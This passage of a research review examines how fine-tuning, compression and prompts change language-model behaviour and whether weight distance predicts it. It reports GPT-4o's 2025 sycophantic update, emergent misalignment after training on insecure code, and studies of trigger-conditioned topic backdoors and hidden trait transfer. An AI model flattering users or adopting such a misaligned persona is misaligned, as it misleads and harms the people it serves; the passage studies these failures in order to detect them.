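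Her noise experiments also test the Fisher formula. The measured KL stayed within 15% of the formula's value below 0.25 nats, but was typically 1.4 times that value beyond 2 nats. This bears on the unexplained result of Liu and colleagues, whose random weight changes did 383 times the predicted damage to Qwen3-1.7B. Those changes raised prediction error by only about 0.13 nats. If the KL was of similar size, the formula should still have been accurate, so a poor estimate of the Fisher matrix is the more likely explanation.

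### Why fine-tuning may break the rule

Felicio's compressed models behaved much as if someone had added random noise of the same Fisher norm, meaning the same ΔθᵀFΔθ. For a given KL, compression shifted the gaps between top tokens by 0.92 to 1.01 times as much as noise did. About half of the shifts (a median of 50.4%) went against the leading token. Training raises the probability of particular tokens, so its shifts need not be balanced. Felicio did not test ordinary fine-tuning, and she warns that users must check her results there before relying on them.

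Two invented updates show how far the ratio could move:

- An update makes the model surer of what it already prefers, moving every (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1). Total variation is 0.3 and no top token changes.
- An update affects only the tenth of positions where the model is almost undecided, moving (0.51, 0.49) to (0.499, 0.501). Average total variation is 0.0011, and 10% of top tokens change, about 91 times the total variation.

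Felicio proves that, for any update, the top token at a position can change only if the total variation between the old and new output distributions there is at least half the top token's probability lead over the runner-up. This limit rules out very little in practice, since the top token in her copies typically changed at 16% of the positions where the limit allows it.

The closest evidence on training comes from Gemma-3 models that developers had trained further to work with 4-bit weights. This training reduced KL to 29–57% of its value under simple rounding to the same format, but reduced flips only to 55–77%. The flip ratios nearly match the square roots of the KL ratios, since √0.29 is 0.54 and √0.57 is 0.75. But this training aims to preserve what the model does, so the results provide little evidence about training that teaches a new task.

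Even an accurate flip rate doesn't determine how many whole answers change. If each token had an independent 1.8% chance of flipping, a 200-token answer would stay unchanged only 2.6% of the time. In practice flips cluster, so more answers would stay the same, but most long answers would still differ somewhere. The flip rate also doesn't determine whether the changed answers become wrong. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL of 0.10 nats on mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

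She advises anyone who can run both models to count the flips directly, which takes no more work than measuring a divergence. Converting from KL or total variation is mainly useful for interpreting figures that others have published.

### Predicting single answers

Finding the questions whose answers may change requires a separate score for each question. Sheng and Lu compared these scores on five updates between real releases with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama-3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2.

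Their baseline is the new model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions this is the probability of the option it picks, and for written answers the average log-probability of its tokens. A signal could do well on its own merely because it duplicates confidence, so they test what it adds:

1. Keep only the questions that the old model answered correctly.
2. On four-fifths of them, fit a logistic regression (a formula that turns scores into a probability) to predict negative flips from confidence alone.
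3. Measure its AUROC on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has served as the test.
4. Do the same with confidence and the new signal together, and record the change in AUROC.

The table gives ranges over the five updates. The added signal is the divergence between the two versions' outputs on the question itself. For the first two benchmarks, this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, between the two versions' probabilities for the answer options. For the others, it is the KL over the 50 most likely tokens at each position, averaged across the new model's answer.

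| Benchmark | Right answers lost (%) | AUROC, confidence alone | Change from adding divergence | Updates with a gain above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 24.7–29.3 | 0.82–0.85 | +0.126 to +0.177 | 5 of 5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.4–47.2 | 0.65–0.74 | +0.187 to +0.334 | 5 of 5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.6–23.6 | 0.62–0.78 | −0.071 to +0.038 | 1 of 5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5.2–55.2 | 0.57–0.68 | −0.007 to +0.086 | 3 of 5 |
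| HumanEval (code) | 10.4–25.4 | 0.42–0.80 | −0.079 to +0.232 | 3 of 5 |
| MBPP (code) | 10.1–14.0 | 0.62–0.79 | −0.020 to +0.112 | 3 of 5 |

Updates that mostly raised average scores still lost many correct answers. Qwen2.5 scored 8.2 points higher than Qwen2 on MMLU-Pro but missed 274 of the 999 questions that Qwen2 had answered correctly. The GPQA figures are less informative because accuracy there was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses.

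Divergence almost inevitably looks like an excellent predictor of negative flips on multiple-choice questions because of how the test works. When the old answer was right, choosing any other option counts as a negative flip. Measuring how far the option probabilities moved is therefore close to checking whether the answer changed, which a team with both models' outputs can do directly. For this reason, Sheng and Lu treat divergence as a direct measure of change on these questions and name the new model's confidence as the best predictor.

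Divergence also predicts less well when nobody knows which old answers were right. On all MMLU-Pro questions, including those the old model got wrong, the AUROC of divergence on its own fell from 0.94–1.00 to 0.67–0.77, because many of the changed answers corrected a mistake. The average AUROC of confidence fell slightly less, from 0.83 to 0.61.

Written answers are a fairer test, because two solutions can differ in many tokens and both be right. Adding divergence to confidence helped little on school mathematics and more on harder mathematics and code. Sheng and Lu hypothesise that a model can write a fluent program with high confidence and still get one step wrong, so comparing outputs along the whole answer catches errors that confidence misses. The code results rest on few cases, with 10 to 17 negative flips per update on HumanEval. The largest gain there, +0.232, came from the Gemma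 update, for which confidence alone did worse than chance.

The best signal also changed from one update to the next on the same benchmark. On MATH, token KL helped most for Qwen2.5 to 3 but did not help for Qwen2 to 2.5, where a measure of how far the model's internal representations had moved added 0.135. Combining all the cross-version signals beat the best single one by more than 0.01 in only 4 of 30 cases, and did 0.198 worse on HumanEval for the Mistral update. This comparison somewhat favours the single signal, because Sheng and Lu identified the best one after seeing the results, which a team choosing in advance could not do.

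Of these scores, a team could compute only the old model's confidence before training starts, because the others require running the new model on the question. On MMLU-Pro, where the model chooses from listed options, the old model's low confidence partly predicted later negative flips, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval, where the model writes programs, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.64, which is close to chance.

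Sheng and Lu also used the scores to send the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. For Qwen2 to 2.5 on school mathematics, confidence caught 40.0% of the negative flips and token KL caught 26.7%. For Gemma on HumanEval, token KL caught 29.4% and confidence caught none, and accuracy rose by 1.8 points. For Llama-3 to 3.1 on MBPP, a related signal caught 30.8% of the flips but did not raise accuracy, because the old model got others of those questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

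They did not test weight-space distance. It does not exist in the usual sense for two of their five updates, because Qwen3 and Gemma 2 have wider layers than their predecessors and the weight matrices cannot be subtracted. Where the weight difference Δθ exists, a team could in principle score each question by computing ΔθᵀFΔθ with that question's own Fisher matrix. This would only approximate the KL on that question, which the team can measure exactly by running both models.

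### Learning from earlier fine-tunes

Another approach uses records of what earlier training runs damaged. Sheng and Lu describe two papers by Jin and Ren as the closest work to their own. The 2024 paper uses associations between old examples and newly learned ones to predict which old examples a model will forget. The 2026 paper records forgetting in a matrix, with a row for each new task and a column for each old example, and relies on the matrix having low rank.

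A low rank means that a few patterns account for most of the entries. In the simplest case, with only one pattern, each task has a strength, each example has a fragility, and the forgetting is the product of the two. If example A had always been forgotten twice as much as example B, a team could test B after a new fine-tune and infer the forgetting of A without testing it.

Such forecasts need statistics from many fine-tuning runs on tasks the researchers can list. A developer who retrains the same model every month could collect these statistics. Sheng and Lu note that the methods do not carry over directly to public releases, where outsiders see only the finished models.

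## Does weight change reveal a shift in persona or style?

A shift in persona can affect every conversation without making any single answer wrong, so counting the questions a model no longer answers correctly may not reveal it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

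### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT‑4o update that the company finished releasing on 25 April and began to withdraw three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which until then had kept sycophancy down.

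Tests before the release, including behavioural ones, mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' impressions. It later called that weighting a mistake.

OpenAI did not publish the distance between the old and new weights, and outsiders cannot compute it because the weights are private. We therefore cannot tell from this case whether measuring the distance would have given a warning. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so its staff could at least have compared how far each one moved the weights. An unusually large change might have led them to test more, but it would not have identified sycophancy as the problem. The staff expected a fairly subtle update, and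 a small distance could have wrongly reassured them.

### How researchers score a persona

The simplest method is a questionnaire with fixed answers. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) read the score directly from the model's token probabilities. For a question with options 1 to 4, they take the probabilities of those four tokens, rescale them to sum to 1 and add up those for the severe answers. If the rescaled probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and options 3 and 4 are severe, the score is 0.7. They don't sample answers, so the score doesn't vary randomly between runs.

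However, the rescaling hides refusals. A model that would decline to answer 99.9% of the time gets the same score as one that always answers, as long as the four options stay in the same proportions. Milano and Marocco used clinical scales for depression and paranoia, which they warn are not validated for artificial agents.

Researchers usually have another language model judge freely written replies. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, had a Qwen3 model rate each reply for alignment and coherence. They counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The judge's verdicts matched GPT-4o's on 97.8% of 678 replies. High agreement is easy to reach when misaligned replies are rare, because a judge that never flags anything is right 97% of the time if 3% of replies are misaligned. The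 correlation of 0.976 between the two judges' alignment scores is better evidence that they agree.

Even with a reliable judge, the result depends on how researchers count. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated an earlier experiment, they found that 4.8% of all replies were misaligned, or 6.6% of the coherent ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research in which misalignment scores for the same replies changed substantially when the judge or threshold changed. Judge scores are therefore safest for comparing two versions of a model using the same judge, threshold and questions. A persona can also drift within a long conversation while the weights stay fixed, so researchers need to give both versions the same prompts.

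Researchers can also look for a trait in the model's activations. The usual tool is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language:

1. Instruct the model to show the trait, have it answer a set of questions, and record its activations at one layer.
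2. Repeat this with an instruction to avoid the trait.
3. Average the activations over each set of replies, and subtract the second average from the first.

The result is the persona vector, v. A new reply's trait score is the projection h·v/‖v‖, where h is the average activation over that reply.

These projections are more reliable for some traits than for others. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), the impoliteness direction separated contemptuous replies from others with an AUROC of 0.98. The sycophancy direction, with its sign reversed, identified replies that pushed back against the user with an AUROC of only 0.57. Failing to push back is only one part of sycophancy, but on this evidence a projection might well have missed the change in GPT-4o.

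### Persona drift after training on school mathematics

Training data can change a model's character even when the data are unrelated to character. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics and measuring the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The score for each trait is the average probability that the model gives the answer typical of that trait.

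| Objective | What training rewards | Dark-triad scores after 400,000–800,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Imitating given answers | Clear rise, the largest |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Preferring a good answer to a rejected one | Clear rise |
| Inoculation prompting | As SFT, but some prompts explicitly request bad behaviour | Clear rise, close to SFT |
| Conditional fine-tuning | As SFT, with a label such as "safe" in the prompt | Some rise |
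| Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | Imitation plus a preference for safe answers over unsafe ones | No significant change |
| KL-regularised fine-tuning | Learning the task while staying close to the old outputs | No significant change |

With less training, most of the shifts were within the margin of error. Scores on tests of truthfulness, toxicity, gender bias and emotional understanding stayed mostly level throughout, so a team relying on those tests would probably have missed the drift.

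Vennemeyer and colleagues used the same learning rate, LoRA settings and number of training tokens for every objective, but they did not measure or equalise how far the weights moved. The distances could still differ, because each objective produces different gradients. The model also learned less mathematics with ORPO, reaching 60.0% accuracy after 800,000 tokens, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting, so ORPO may have kept the persona stable partly by changing the model less. Drift also grew with more training, which usually increases ‖Δθ‖. The results are therefore compatible with the size of the update mattering most. Comparing checkpoints with equal ‖Δθ‖, or at least equal accuracy, would be a fairer test.

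The KL result is puzzling because the penalty had a weight of 0.001, so a divergence of one nat would add only 0.001 to the loss. (The published formula subtracts the penalty, presumably by mistake.) Training on unsafe answers as examples to avoid might explain ORPO's stability, but DPO's models drifted despite training on such answers too.

### Broad shifts after narrow training

Emergent misalignment is a much larger change, and Awasthi and colleagues hope to explain it with their spillover theorem. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with undisclosed security flaws, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. According to Drake and Eberstadt, this happened in roughly 20% of GPT-4o's replies and 50% of GPT-4.1's. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite a later paper by Betley and colleagues, on "weird generalization", as evidence that narrow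 training can shift a model's whole persona.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data. At first, a few good examples appeared to realign the models almost immediately, but most of this recovery came from a difference in response lengths. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

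In a controlled setting, the spread of a persona is regular enough to predict. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026; not the team that counted changed weights in RL) trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic replies about one subject, then measured how often the persona appeared in that subject and in others. They converted each rate to a probit, the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of a normal distribution lies. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, and 84% has a probit of 1.

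In this plot, the rate in a new subject rose almost linearly with the rate in the training subject, and most models followed roughly the same line. For models left out of the fit, the predicted rates had a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe replies.

Sycophancy rates were about the same in new subjects as in the training subject. A model that learned to flatter users on legal questions did so about as often on finance and sport. If the GPT-4o update behaved the same way, a sycophancy test on almost any subject would have caught the problem.

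### The size and rank of the update

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether constraining the update limits the spread. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, neither the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning nor the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, changed the slope of the line for unsafe replies by more than 0.13. These settings reduced the spread mainly by reducing how much the model learned in the training subject.

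The choice of layers mattered more. When the researchers trained only three consecutive layers, the slope from medical to do-it-yourself questions was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Suppose one model is trained on the first three layers and another on the last three. Both start with 50% unsafe replies on medicine and 16% on do-it-yourself, and training raises the medical rate to 84%. The medical probit rises by 1, so the do-it-yourself probit rises by 0.63 in the first model and 0.37 in the second, which brings their do-it-yourself rates to 36% and 26%. A norm over the whole model could not distinguish these cases. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

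Drake and Eberstadt varied the size of the update more directly. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, both without a penalty on ‖Δθ‖² and with three increasingly strong penalties. Without a penalty, 0.12% of replies to unrelated questions were misaligned. With the penalties, from weakest to strongest, the rates were 0.75%, 0.62% and 1.12%, which they regard as too low to count as a broad shift. The strongest penalty restricted learning, since the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to 0%.

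Restricting the size of the update therefore did not produce the persona. The experiment cannot show whether a smaller update would suppress a persona shift, because full fine-tuning on this data produced no shift. Drake and Eberstadt also ran the experiment only once with each penalty.

LoRA did shift the persona on the same data, and lower ranks shifted it more. The share of misaligned replies was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. Predicting a larger shift from more trainable weights would have ranked these models in exactly the wrong order. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little room to learn the flawed code as a separate skill, so training draws on a harmful persona already in the model. The pattern may be specific to large models, since versions with 7 and 14 billion weights gave at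 most about 2% misaligned replies at every rank.

The content of the data mattered even when the training method stayed the same. About 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's replies were misaligned after full fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, compared with about 1% after training on good medical advice with the same settings. The two datasets were matched, so the weight updates may well have had similar lengths, but this would need to be measured.

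### The share of an update along a trait direction

If researchers know a trait's direction in weight space, they can measure how much of an update points that way. For example, in a model with two weights, moving one unit along (1, 0) could raise the sycophancy score by 20 points, while moving along (0, 1) leaves it unchanged.

| Update | Length | Cosine with trait direction | Distance along trait direction | Change in score |
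|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.40) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | +6.0 |
| (0.03, 0.499) | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.03 | +0.6 |
| (0.30, 4.99) | 5.0 | 0.06 | 0.30 | +6.0 |

The first two updates have the same length, but the first changes the score ten times as much as the second. Although the longest update has a cosine of only 0.06, it changes the score as much as the first because it is ten times as long. Predicting the change therefore requires multiplying the cosine by the length, and this works only while the effect stays roughly linear.

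Persona vectors allow the same calculation in activations. A weight change can move activations along such a vector. Suppose training adds vaᵀ to a weight matrix, where v is the persona vector and a is another vector. For an input h, the layer's output then changes by (a·h)v. If a·h is about the same for every prompt, the update moves the activations along v by a roughly constant amount. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that adding such a constant vector is equivalent to steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a persona vector to the activations by hand. The matrix vaᵀ has rank 1, which may explain why emergent misalignment can occur even with rank-1 adapters, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes.

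According to *Where is the Mind?*, Chen and colleagues found that persona vectors predict the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt's results agree. They computed the cosine between the change in average activations and a direction for the misaligned persona, and got +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Ranking the models by their share of misaligned replies gives the same order.

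Activations changed by 154 units under full fine-tuning and 88 at rank 1, but the fully fine-tuned model behaved better, so the size of the change would have been misleading. Multiplying these sizes by their cosines with the persona direction gives movements along it of about −15 and +15, respectively. The comparison somewhat favours the persona-direction measure, because Drake and Eberstadt derived the direction from LoRA models that had become misaligned.

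They also measured movement back towards the model's state before instruction tuning. This movement was large in all the instruction-tuned models, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.80, whether the training code was secure or insecure and whether the method was LoRA or full fine-tuning. It did not separate the misaligned models from the others, although a change this large could easily raise an alarm.

Experiments that add or remove the persona direction provide evidence that it affects behaviour. Adding it to another model's activations made 2.83% of replies misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing it from the model trained on harmful medical advice cut misaligned replies from 21% to 10%, so about half of the effect did not depend on that direction at the layers tested.

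Drake and Eberstadt steered a smaller model away from the direction while training it on harmful medical advice, but its misaligned replies rose from about 24% to 50%. They think the training overcompensated for the steering.

Persona vectors may remain useful across several updates. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and found that they still steered the finished, instruction-tuned model. A team could perhaps reuse a vector from an older version, but it should run both versions over the same text, as when comparing outputs.

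### Trait directions in the weights

A persona vector can score an update only if the team runs the new model. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a 2026 conference paper, looks for traits in the weights instead. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on replies that show a trait and another on replies that show its opposite. The trait direction is the difference between the two sets of weights:

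w = θ⁺ − θ⁻

Subtracting one update from the other removes what both copies learned, such as the format of the replies. If the updates are s + t and s − t, where s is the shared change and t is the change specific to the trait, their difference w is 2t. Adding w to a model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting w weakens it.

To check another fine-tune, the researchers compute the cosine between its Δθ and w. When w was a direction for "evil", the cosine distinguished updates produced by data that cause emergent misalignment from those produced by control data, with a few exceptions. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. The method is attractive mainly because it might detect misbehaviour too rare to appear in any test. But a team would then have no behavioural evidence for checking whether its own update was one of the exceptions.

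Drake and Eberstadt also found the misaligned persona in the weights. When they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on insecure code with LoRA, the update's component along the persona direction was 3.7 times as large as that of a random update of the same norm. The ratio was 1.7 for LoRA on secure code and about 1.4 for full fine-tuning on either dataset. Because the random updates had the same norm, these differences come from the direction of the updates rather than their size.

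*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) compared the size of an update with its other features. Paul trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer either harmful or unhelpful answers, with otherwise identical settings. In a pilot with six adapters, the two kinds had the same norms after the same number of training steps. A classifier that used only norms to tell them apart had an AUROC of 0.275, worse than chance. One that used the distribution of singular values scored 1.00, though this rests on only eight pairs.

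In the larger experiment, the adapters trained towards harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 15.3% for those trained towards unhelpful answers and 11.2% for ordinary fine-tunes. If the norms of the first two groups matched as closely as in the pilot, they could not have predicted the difference in compliance between those groups.

Within the harmful group, however, compliance rose almost perfectly with the number of training steps (Spearman 0.986), and in the pilot the norms rose with the steps too. So weight distance would probably have ranked these adapters well by compliance. As with forgetting, it seems to work best when the updates differ only in training length.

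Scores from Paul's full classifier, which combined size, shape and direction, had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance across 24 adapters. But the classifier failed on adapters he had built from activation differences instead of training. It rated all of them as healthier than every adapter trained on preferences, so it would need recalibrating for each method of producing adapters.

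Even a direction chosen for its link to misalignment can also fail to identify harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) computed the direction that would increase a measure of misalignment fastest from the original weights. The updates that had made three models broadly misaligned had cosines of only 0.0028 to 0.0037 with this direction, lower than the cosine for a first training step on harmless chat. A random direction in a model with 10 billion weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so the updates did lean slightly towards misalignment, but the cosine could not separate harmful training from harmless training. The direction that increases misalignment fastest at the start is evidently a poor guide to where a long training run ends.

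### Knowing which trait to look for

The main limit of trait directions is that someone has to choose the trait in advance. OpenAI would have needed to think of sycophancy before checking GPT-4o's update against a sycophancy direction. A team that has thought of a trait can also test for it by asking the model questions, so a direction is most useful for behaviour that ordinary questions do not bring out.

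A label such as "misaligned" may be too broad. Drake and Eberstadt derived persona directions from models trained on insecure code and on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. After correcting for the uneven spread of activations, they found cosines of only 0.03 to 0.27 between these directions. Repeated training runs on the insecure code gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. Removing the direction derived from code did not correct the misaligned behaviour of the model trained on medical advice.

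A team could check many traits at once. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses 53, from "curious" to "opportunistic", with 40 prompts for each. The choice of prompts also matters, because a change can be missed if the prompts don't bring it out. In *Personality Vector* (2025), versions of Llama-3.1-8B tuned for particular personalities differed internally from the original on a personality questionnaire, but not significantly on mathematics problems.

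*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) studies models that pick up a hidden trait from another model's outputs. Its "weight lens" can search a long list of candidate words for the trait with little compute, because it doesn't run the tuned model. It gives each word a direction in the original model's activations, then adds up the squared components of the LoRA update along that direction over all layers. The true trait ranked at or near the top of the list for every model, even when it did not show in the images the model generated, but the method can only find a trait if the right word is on the list.

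In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to identify what fine-tuning changed without a list of possible changes to check. They trained a LoRA adapter that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes the model describe in words how it has changed. They created 4,760 small updates, each of which made a model favour one topic, but only when the prompt contained a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these updates and tested it on the other 100.

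A judge scored the descriptions from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter's descriptions averaged 4.76. Descriptions obtained by asking the tuned model directly what it had learned scored 1.21, and guesses based on its replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked on higher-rank updates and on full fine-tunes, though it did less well on full fine-tunes of this model. Here, inspecting the weights reveals a persona that ordinary questions would almost certainly miss.

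The adapter could describe only the kind of change it was trained to describe. When Goel and colleagues applied it to models trained on news stories, its score fell to 1.25. A separate adapter trained on news scored 4.22 on those models but 1.22 on hidden topics. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of training examples and expect more varied ones to help. Another adapter, trained to report the secret codes, found none of the 100 codes in any of the five models they tested. For now, someone has to anticipate what kind of change an update might contain and build examples of it before an adapter can describe it.

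## How prompt changes compare with weight changes

Users can change a model's persona without training it by asking for a different one in the prompt. The replies may then differ greatly, although the weight distance is zero. Smaller changes happen by accident when users word a question differently or ask it late in a long conversation.

The effect of rewording prompts gives a baseline for judging a weight update. If an update changes 5% of a model's answers and rewording the questions changes 10%, users already see larger differences when they rephrase a question. If rewording changes only 0.5%, the update changes ten times as many answers as rewording does.

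An update that falls below the baseline can still do harm, because its changes may all be in the same direction. Suppose rewording a request raises a model's flattery score by 0.5 for half of users and lowers it by 0.5 for the other half, leaving the average unchanged. An update that raises every user's score by 0.3 changes each score less, but it raises the average by 0.3.

### Sampling and rewording

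A model that samples its answers can answer the same question differently each time. If it answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, two samples disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If an update changes those probabilities to 0.45 and 0.55, a sample from the old model and one from the new disagree 51% of the time. A team comparing single samples would see about half the answers change and might blame the update, although two samples from the old model disagree nearly as often. Greedy decoding avoids this sampling noise, and so does comparing the probabilities directly, which gives a total variation of 0.15.

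Sampling the same prompt repeatedly can also make a model look more stable than it is. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers gave models data on gene activity and asked for the 20 most important genes. With some prompts, a model returned nearly the same list on every run, but it returned a different list for the same data when the prompt's emphasis changed slightly. Part of that difference may be a reasonable response to a different request.

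The effect of rewording varies a lot between tasks. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how novel models' outputs are, compares six wordings of one request. Across the 15 pairs of wordings, the Spearman correlation between models' average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75, so a new wording often changed which models scored higher. Mistral Large 4, the model most sensitive to wording, scored 5.16 with the original wording and 7.97 with another.

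*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) is about models that stand in for human participants in behavioural studies. The score varied by up to 13.3 percentage points across three wordings of the same instructions. Changing the design of the simulated participant affected the score more than rewording did in all four combinations of model and study.

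*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two things to attend to first, such as a painting or a dog left out in the rain. Paraphrasing 262 of these prompts caused no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the living subject first. Two judges had to accept each paraphrase, which probably removed rewrites that changed the question. Individual answers could also have changed without changing the average, as can happen with negative flips. A team therefore needs to measure the baseline on its own model and kind of question.

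Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain the effect with the same calculus that supports the size view of weight changes. Let h be the model's hidden state at some layer for one wording, and Δh the difference when the wording changes. For a small Δh, the change in the log-probability of a token y is at most about

‖∇ log π(y|h)‖ × ‖Δh‖

where the first factor is the rate at which the log-probability responds to the hidden state. In Llama-3.2-3B, ‖Δh‖ grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, so the model spread apart prompts that meant the same thing. An image classifier, by contrast, drew pictures of the same class together in most of its layers.

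The output may change little even when the limit is high, just as a long Δθ may have little effect. The approximation may also be poor when Δh is as large as 70. Still, within each model family, models with a higher average limit tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When Liu and Chu edited open-ended requests to a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, typing errors moved the hidden states most, followed by changes in spacing and punctuation, and then synonyms.

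Liu and Chu also combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each dataset. In 9 of 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. Some of that variation may come from a shift that changes every token's score by the same amount, which has no effect on the output. All 11 models have at most 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

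### What a system prompt changes inside a model

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message to set the model's role, rules or style. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how far into a model the prompt's effects reach. They tested 17 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 100 questions, both without a system prompt and with each of 20 system prompts.

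At each layer they compared activations with and without the system prompt, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X hold the activations without the prompt, one row per token, and Y those with it. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

with Frobenius norms throughout. This equals the cosine between two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which list how similar each token's activations are to every other token's. CKA is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match and 0 if they have nothing in common.

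For example, suppose four tokens have activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a system prompt doubles the first coordinate of each. Then XᵀX, YᵀY and YᵀX are diagonal, with entries (2, 2), (8, 2) and (4, 2), and CKA is 20/(√8 × √68), or 0.86. Doubling both coordinates, or rotating all four points together, would give a CKA of 1.

Usama and Chang define a prompt's penetration as the share of layers with an average CKA below 0.95. Comparisons under identical prompts gave an average CKA of 0.997 ± 0.003, so the threshold is well outside ordinary variation. They say the threshold is about 300 standard deviations below that average, but their figures give about 16. Penetration averaged over prompts ranged from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. It also depended on the kind of instruction, as these averages over the 14 smaller models show.

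| Kind of system prompt | Example | Penetration (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Be a grumpy old man | 50.3 |
| Format | Reply only in bullet points | 44.5 |
| Domain | Be a cardiologist | 26.2 |
| Safety | Refuse requests about hacking | 7.3 |
| Minimal | Be a helpful assistant | 4.9 |

Usama and Chang conclude from the low figure for safety prompts that models register these instructions without deeply acting on them. In the same 14 models, a simple classifier could distinguish the five kinds of prompt by their activation differences at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%.

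But CKA could produce the same result because it ignores constant shifts in activations. If a prompt adds one fixed vector to the activations of every token, subtracting the column averages removes it, and CKA stays at exactly 1. Steering with a persona vector makes this kind of change and can alter behaviour considerably. A safety prompt might work in a similar way, in which case the classifier would easily detect a shift that leaves CKA unchanged.

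Like weight distance, CKA also measures the size of a change but not its direction. Telling a model that it has no restrictions gave almost the same CKA profile across layers as telling it to refuse harmful requests, with an average correlation of 0.997.

To relate penetration to behaviour, Usama and Chang compared the replies that each model gave under the 20 prompts. They scored the overlap between replies with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. They measured output change as one minus the average ROUGE-L. Across the 17 models, output change had a Spearman correlation of 0.761 with penetration.

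Format prompts change wording mechanically, and without them the correlation was 0.645. The quoted p-value of 0.032 matches a sample of 11 models, so this check may not cover all 17. Because the correlation is across models, it does not establish that the prompts that penetrate deepest within one model change its replies most.

The replies differed a good deal even where penetration was low. SmolLM2-1.7B had a penetration of 4.2% but an output change of 0.493, compared with an output change of 0.683 for OLMo-2-7B. Decoding was greedy and the weights were fixed, so the changes in each model's replies came from the prompts alone. But ROUGE-L compares wording, so two replies with the same content can score as very different.

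### Context as an implicit weight change

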